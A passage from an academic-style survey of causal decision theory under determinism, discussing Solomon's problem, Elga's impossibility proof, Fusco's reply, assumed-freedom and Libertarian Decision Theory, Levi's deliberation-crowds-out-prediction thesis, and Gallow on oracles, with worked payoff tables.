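
Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, call this a different challenge from the one in which CDT recommends betting on the impossible. They blame the assumption that the laws would have been different if she had acted differently, and suggest two ways to avoid it. One is to allow impossible worlds, where the actual past and laws hold but she does otherwise. The other is to treat "the laws" as a fixed label for the actual laws, as in Ahmed's bet on the past. Either way, the expected value of endorsing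 L equals her credence in L, and the expected value of denying L equals her credence that L is false.

The first proposal also bears on Solomon's claim that an impossible outcome has no sensible utility, because Williamson and Sandgren assign each impossible world a utility based on the outcomes that hold in it. But Kment points out that standard CDT with either proposal added still gives the wrong answer in Ahmed's bet on the past. We have to combine either proposal with Selective Causal Decision Theory to get both cases right. In *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, McNamara (2024) also replies to counterexamples of this kind and argues that CDT is not mainly at fault.

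Elga proves that no theory can deliver both verdicts a causalist wants if it defines an option's value as its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. This very broad class of theories includes EDT and most versions of CDT, which differ over what supposing involves.

The proof uses two problems with the same options and the same initial credences. In the first, the agent endorses some deterministic laws D by raising her hand and denies them by not raising it. She thinks D is more likely true than false, so she should raise it. The second is Elga's "Newcomb on the past". H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. She greatly wants H to be true and slightly prefers not to raise her hand, so by causal dominance she should not raise it.

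If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true. If D is true and she doesn't, H must be false. Two cells therefore get zero probability:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she doesn't | 0 | d | e | f |

For endorsing D to be the better option in the first problem, D must be more probable if she raises her hand than not-D is if she doesn't. So a is greater than d + f, and therefore greater than d. In the second problem, not raising her hand must be the better option however much more she cares about H than about her hand. Raising it therefore can't make H more probable, so a + b is at most d, and therefore a is at most d, which contradicts the first result.

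Elga compares the proof with Solomon's bonus argument. In both, the inconsistent cells get no probability, and the theory then fails to give both verdicts a causalist wants. Elga also shows that if supposing either option leaves the agent's credences in H and in D unchanged, her credence in D is at most one half. In that case, a and e both equal her credence in D. Since d = a + b and the second row adds up to 1, a + e can't exceed 1. A causalist who wants to hold both the past and the laws fixed therefore can't be confident of any deterministic laws.

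One possible repair is to let supposition vary between decisions, holding the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second. Elga asks how such a theory would handle decisions that combine the two, and notes that Solomon considers and rejects a similar idea.

Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, instead challenges Elga's assumption that an agent who starts both problems with the same credences also evaluates them with the same credences. As she leans towards an option, she becomes more confident that an accurate predictor foresaw it, so her credences in the states shift. Because the two problems offer different prizes, deliberation can move her credences in different directions.

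In Fusco's example, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that you would go there. If you begin 75% confident that she predicted Hoboken, staying has an expected payoff of $7.50 and going $3.75. On Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, you become steadily more confident that you will stay, and you stay. In a second problem, you have $20 in the bank if a predictor foresaw that you would stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus whatever she predicted. Going is $5 better either way, so you go, even though you began with the same credences as in the first problem.

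If you face both problems at once, their payoffs add up. Staying pays $30 or nothing, and going pays $25 or $20, depending on the prediction. Neither option dominates, so CDT isn't committed to either in advance. Fusco accepts that no single set of credences could justify both of the choices Elga wants, but denies that a causalist needs one. But the reply works only if an agent may revise her credences about her own choice while she is still making it.

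## Assuming the choice is free, and agents that predict themselves

Under the assumed-freedom repair (FFCD in Solomon's paper), the agent, when deciding, leaves out every state in which her present choice is predetermined and scales up her credences in the rest until they add up to one. This deletes the same states for every option, so no blanks remain and dominance reasoning works again. The revised-probability repair, by contrast, deletes different cells for different options.

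In the six-state Newcomb problem, only S5 and S6 survive. They had equal credences, so each now has a weight of 0.50:

Opaque box alone: 0.50 × 1,000,000 = $500,000

Both boxes: 0.50 × 1,001,000 + 0.50 × 1,000 = $501,000

The agent takes both boxes even if she is nearly certain that her choice is predetermined. The bonus that caused problems for the revised-probability repair has no effect here, because it pays only in states she has excluded.

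In Ahmed's bet, assuming the choice is free makes the agent decide against her evidence. The assumption leaves only the column in which nothing determines her choice, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 −$10. She therefore takes Bet 1, although she is 96% sure that her choice is predetermined. By her own credences, she is certain to lose a dollar if she takes Bet 1 and at least 92% likely (0.48 / 0.52) to win one if she takes Bet 2. She would even pay 90 cents to get out of both bets.

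The problem seems worse in Betting on the Laws. If the laws L are deterministic, the scientist's choice is predetermined in every state where L holds. She therefore leaves out all those states and denies laws she is almost certain are true, whereas standard CDT only permitted her to deny them.

Solomon finds the repair most explicitly in the work of the philosopher James Joyce, and thinks interventionist theories such as Judea Pearl's are plausibly committed to it too. An interventionist works out what an act would do by treating it as set from outside and cut off from its usual causes, so that the past no longer settles it.

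### Whether a settled choice is still a decision

If an agent is certain of determinism, as Suzie is, the repair leaves her with no states. Joyce accepts something close to this. In a 2016 passage that Sandgren and Williamson quote, Joyce says that an agent whose states each entail a single act is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". She can find out what she will do, but she has no decision to make, so CDT can't give her bad advice.

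Sobel defended a blunter version in 1988, arguing that such an agent cannot consistently think that both actions are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson object that, by this reasoning, anyone convinced of determinism would never face a decision, because she thinks that the past and the laws allow only one of her options.

Joyce avoids this result by saying that whether someone has a choice depends on how we describe the problem. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella could use the state "it rains, and the laws determine that I take the umbrella", and under that description she has no choice. But she only needs the states "rain" and "no rain", which leave her choice open. Ahmed's bet has no coarser description like this, because the money depends on what the past determines.

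Sandgren and Williamson reply that it is odd for an agent's interests to make this difference. A compatibilist, who thinks that people can choose freely even if determinism is true, doesn't let someone excuse an ordinary choice by saying that the universe made it. They see no reason why the excuse should become a good one once she stands to win or lose money on a deterministic hypothesis. She still doesn't know which option she is determined to choose, so she can treat both as open.

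Sandgren and Williamson also think that agents in these cases can need different advice. In one example, state P determines that the agent takes the second option, while Q and R determine that the agent takes the first. The first option is worth 0 in P, −100 in Q and 200 in R. The second is worth 100 in P and 0 in Q and R. Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian is practically certain of R. Sandgren and Williamson say that Barbara should take the second option and Ian the first, but Joyce's response gives neither of them any advice.

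Their last case, Partial Determination, is the hardest for Joyce. The agent has three options, and each state rules out just one of them.

| | P (rules out A1) | Q (rules out A2) | R (rules out A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every state leaves two options open, so even by Joyce's standard the agent has a real choice. With a credence of one third in each state, standard CDT scores A1 at 33.3 and the others at 6.7, so it recommends A1. But A1 yields 100 only in the state that rules it out, so she gets nothing if she takes it. Selective Causal Decision Theory leaves out the three impossible combinations of option and state. It scores A1 at 0 and the others at 10, so it permits either A2 or A3.

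Letting her revise her credences as she deliberates doesn't help standard CDT much. Sandgren and Williamson calculate that, under Joyce's account of deliberation, she could settle in a state where all three options score about 5.3 and she is 17/19 (89%) confident that she will take A1.

One could say that she does face a choice but learns which one only when she finds out which state is actual. That doesn't help her while she is deciding.

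The case also raises a problem for the repair that assumes the choice is free. None of the three states fully determines her choice, so if the repair excludes only states that do, all three remain, along with the impossible cells. If it excludes every state that rules out at least one option, no states remain. A defender of the repair needs a further rule for choices that the past constrains but doesn't determine.

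### The argument for assuming freedom

In the 2018 talk, Solomon considers a dominance argument for an agent who is deciding whether to reason as though she were free. If her choice is predetermined, the outcome is already fixed and the assumption does her no harm. If her choice isn't predetermined, the assumption is true and she reasons well by making it. So it seems she can't do worse by assuming she is free.

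But deciding how to reason is itself a decision, and the past may have settled that one too. If it has, the table for that decision also has blanks, so dominance fails there as well. The agent could try to justify assuming that this second decision is free, but that would take a third decision, and so on. The regress stops if she assumes that she is free without first deciding to do so on the basis of an argument.

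This makes the assumption seem less like wishful thinking and more like something an agent must assume in order to decide at all. But the regress argument should persuade only someone who has already rejected the other repairs. If the subjunctive-utility repair is acceptable, we can fill in the blanks in the second table the same way as those in the first, and no regress begins.

Solomon later developed the idea into Libertarian Decision Theory, where "libertarian" refers to the view that free choices are not determined. In *Betting on Freedom*, a seminar talk at the Australian National University, Solomon (2021) says the theory requires rational agents to suppose that their choices are not predetermined "or otherwise under the authority of the laws". In the talk's abstract, Solomon calls betting against one's evidence the most pressing objection and compares two versions of the theory.

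Hard Libertarian Decision Theory relies on a form of incompatibilism, the view that free choice and determinism cannot both be real, to answer the objection. If only a free agent can decide anything, it makes sense to set aside the states in which she isn't free. But Solomon finds this implausible when the laws merely constrain a choice, as they do in Partial Determination. The Soft version fits better with compatibilism, but it makes it harder to explain why betting against the evidence could be rational. Solomon offers several ways to reduce this worry but concedes that none is fully satisfactory.

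Solomon (2022) was more confident a year and a half later, in *Libertarian Decision Theory*, a talk to a research group at the London School of Economics. Solomon's new argument, the "Free Will Wager", was meant to justify betting against the evidence and to show that causal decision theory is exactly as compatibilist as it should be. According to the abstract, the theory also gives the right results in a number of cases of predetermination, and a full version of the paper deals with chancy laws and mere constraints.

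The abstract does not give the wager's steps, and no paper or recording that does seems to be public, although the organisers routinely publish recordings of their talks. The name recalls Pascal's wager, and the 2018 dominance argument has a similar structure, so the new argument may be a version of the old one, but this is a guess. Until the steps are available, the 2021 concession is the better guide to how well the theory can answer its main objection.

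### What an agent may believe about her own choice

Assuming that a choice is free is different from having no opinion about what one will choose. An agent can be 99% sure that she will order red wine while thinking that nothing has settled the matter. She can also be fairly sure that her choice is settled without having any idea what it will be. In the six-state table, the agent is 80% confident that her choice is predetermined, but she thinks one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely to be the predetermined choice. Solomon's problem doesn't require her to be certain which choice the past has fixed.

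Some philosophers think that a deliberating agent shouldn't have credences about her own choice. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a weak and a strong version of this view. On the weak version, she must regard each option as a serious possibility while she is choosing, so she can't be certain that she will take a particular one. On the strong version, she shouldn't assign any probability to taking any of the options.

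Levi argues for the strong version by considering bets. Suppose an agent prefers walking to taking the bus, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she walks. She can make sure that the ticket pays, and she wants to walk anyway, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $10. If the price she would pay measures her credence, she is already certain that she will walk. The weak version then implies that taking the bus is not an option for her. The same would be true of every decision, so principles of rational choice would never rule out anything an agent could do. Levi concludes that an agent's probabilities for her own choices have no place in deliberation, though having them isn't incoherent.

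The argument's obvious weak point is that it uses bets to measure credence. Her willingness to pay $9.99 shows that she can make the ticket pay, not that she was sure, before anyone offered it, that she would walk. Wlodek Rabinowicz made the related objection in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that being ready to buy the ticket and walk doesn't imply being ready to buy the ticket considered on its own. Levi answers that if walking is an option for her, she can have no doubt that she would carry it out. If she is betting without that control, she isn't deliberating about whether to walk.

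Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that the strong version is false and would create gaps in an agent's credences every time she deliberated. She might be 50% confident in the afternoon that she will have red wine with dinner. On the strong version, this credence has to vanish when she starts to deliberate, and a credence has to reappear once she has decided. Neither change is a response to evidence in the way Bayesians require. She can also compare how likely her options are while she deliberates. She surely thinks she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to order either than a shot of petrol.

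Gaps in an agent's credences about her own choices would also create gaps in her other credences. If Hájek is choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a credence that she will worry. Similarly, suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks that the predictor is 99% likely to be right whichever option she takes. If she is 50% confident that the million is there, she must also be 50% confident that she will take one box. Without a credence about her choice, she can't have one about the money either. She could still use the dominance argument for two-boxing, which doesn't need that credence, but in many other decisions involving predictors her options would have no expected utility.

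Levi's defenders could say that it is absurd for an agent to do something because she thinks she is likely to do it. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply that accepts this but denies that we need to ban agents from having credences about their own acts. These credences are harmless as long as an act's probability isn't used to calculate any act's expected utility, and CDT's formula doesn't use it.

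That is right about the formula, but the agent's credence in an act can still affect her credences in the states. In the case Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether she will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in that city. If she is certain that the prediction is right, and survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, then CDT gives going to Aleppo an expected utility equal to her credence that she will go to Damascus. The more she expects to go to one city, the higher CDT rates going to the other. So Levi is wrong to think that credences in acts are useless, though whether they ought to have this influence is a separate question.

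Part of the disagreement may be verbal. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that it often depends on what people mean by terms such as "belief", "intention" and "prediction", and that Joyce, who rejects Levi's thesis, accepts much the same idea under another name. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, proposes the milder condition that a deliberating agent's beliefs must not settle how she will decide, but that her decision must settle what she will do.

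Even if Levi's strong version were true, it wouldn't solve Solomon's problem. An agent with a credence of 0.40 that the past determines her to take one box must have a credence of at least 0.40 that she will take one box. So if she can't have a credence that she will take one box, she also can't have a credence that the past determines her to do so. CDT would then lack weights for the predetermined states as well as utilities for some of their cells.

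The assumed-freedom repair is less demanding because the agent keeps her 80% credence that her choice is predetermined and her opinion about what she will do. She leaves out the predetermined states only when scoring her options. Her beliefs don't vanish when she starts to deliberate, so Hájek's objections about disappearing credences don't apply. The repair is closer to how the philosopher Katia Vavova introduces the idea behind Levi's thesis, as a ban on considering evidence about what one is likely to do. Solomon likewise says that Libertarian Decision Theory captures the motivation for Levi's thesis while avoiding its worst problems. The theory is also meant to be consistent with Skyrms's account of deliberation, which Fusco uses and which requires an agent to have changing credences about her own choice.

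The drawback is that she now has two sets of probabilities. Today she must treat it as certainly false that today's choice is predetermined. If someone asks her tomorrow to bet on whether it was, she can use her actual credence, because by then she only has to assume that tomorrow's choice is free.

### News from the future

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes a case that might seem to raise Solomon's problem without determinism. You can have either $1 or $100, and an oracle who sees the future tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow says you should still take the $100. The prophecy hasn't changed what you want or what each choice would get you. If you took the $100, either the oracle wouldn't have said what she did or she would have been wrong.

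Both of those outcomes are possible, so each has a utility. The oracle spoke before you chose, but what she knew depended on your choice, so you don't have to hold the truth of her prophecy fixed when you consider taking the $100. The prophecy differs in this way from the distant past and the laws. Whether you have to hold fixed a fact that you predict your choice from depends on whether your choice affects it, not on whether it is about the past or the future.

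Gallow's broader claim is that foreknowledge poses no new problem for CDT. Some of the alleged problems aren't problems, and others are old ones in a new form. In one example, a pauper who is about to go into battle can spend his life savings on armour, which would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90%. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If b is his credence that he will buy the armour, and he values his life ten times as much as his savings, CDT gives these scores:

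Buy: 9 + b

Don't buy: 11 − 9b

Under CDT, the agent should buy if b is above one fifth and not buy if it is below. Gallow thinks it is a fault in CDT that what he should do depends on the agent's prediction about himself, but CDT has the same fault in Death in Damascus, which doesn't involve an oracle.

Gallow attributes other cases to mistaken accounts of what would happen if one acted differently. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and an oracle has told you that the coin will land tails. If we work out what would happen from the coin's chances alone, we value the bet at $25, which is plainly wrong. To fix this, Gallow proposes Causal Independence, the principle that anything that doesn't causally depend on your choice would stay the same if you chose differently. The coin would still land tails, so the bet is worth −$50.

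This works for the coin, but the principle can't hold without restriction when a choice is predetermined, because keeping both the past and the laws fixed would leave Suzie only one choice. So Gallow's claim about foreknowledge can be correct without solving Solomon's problem.
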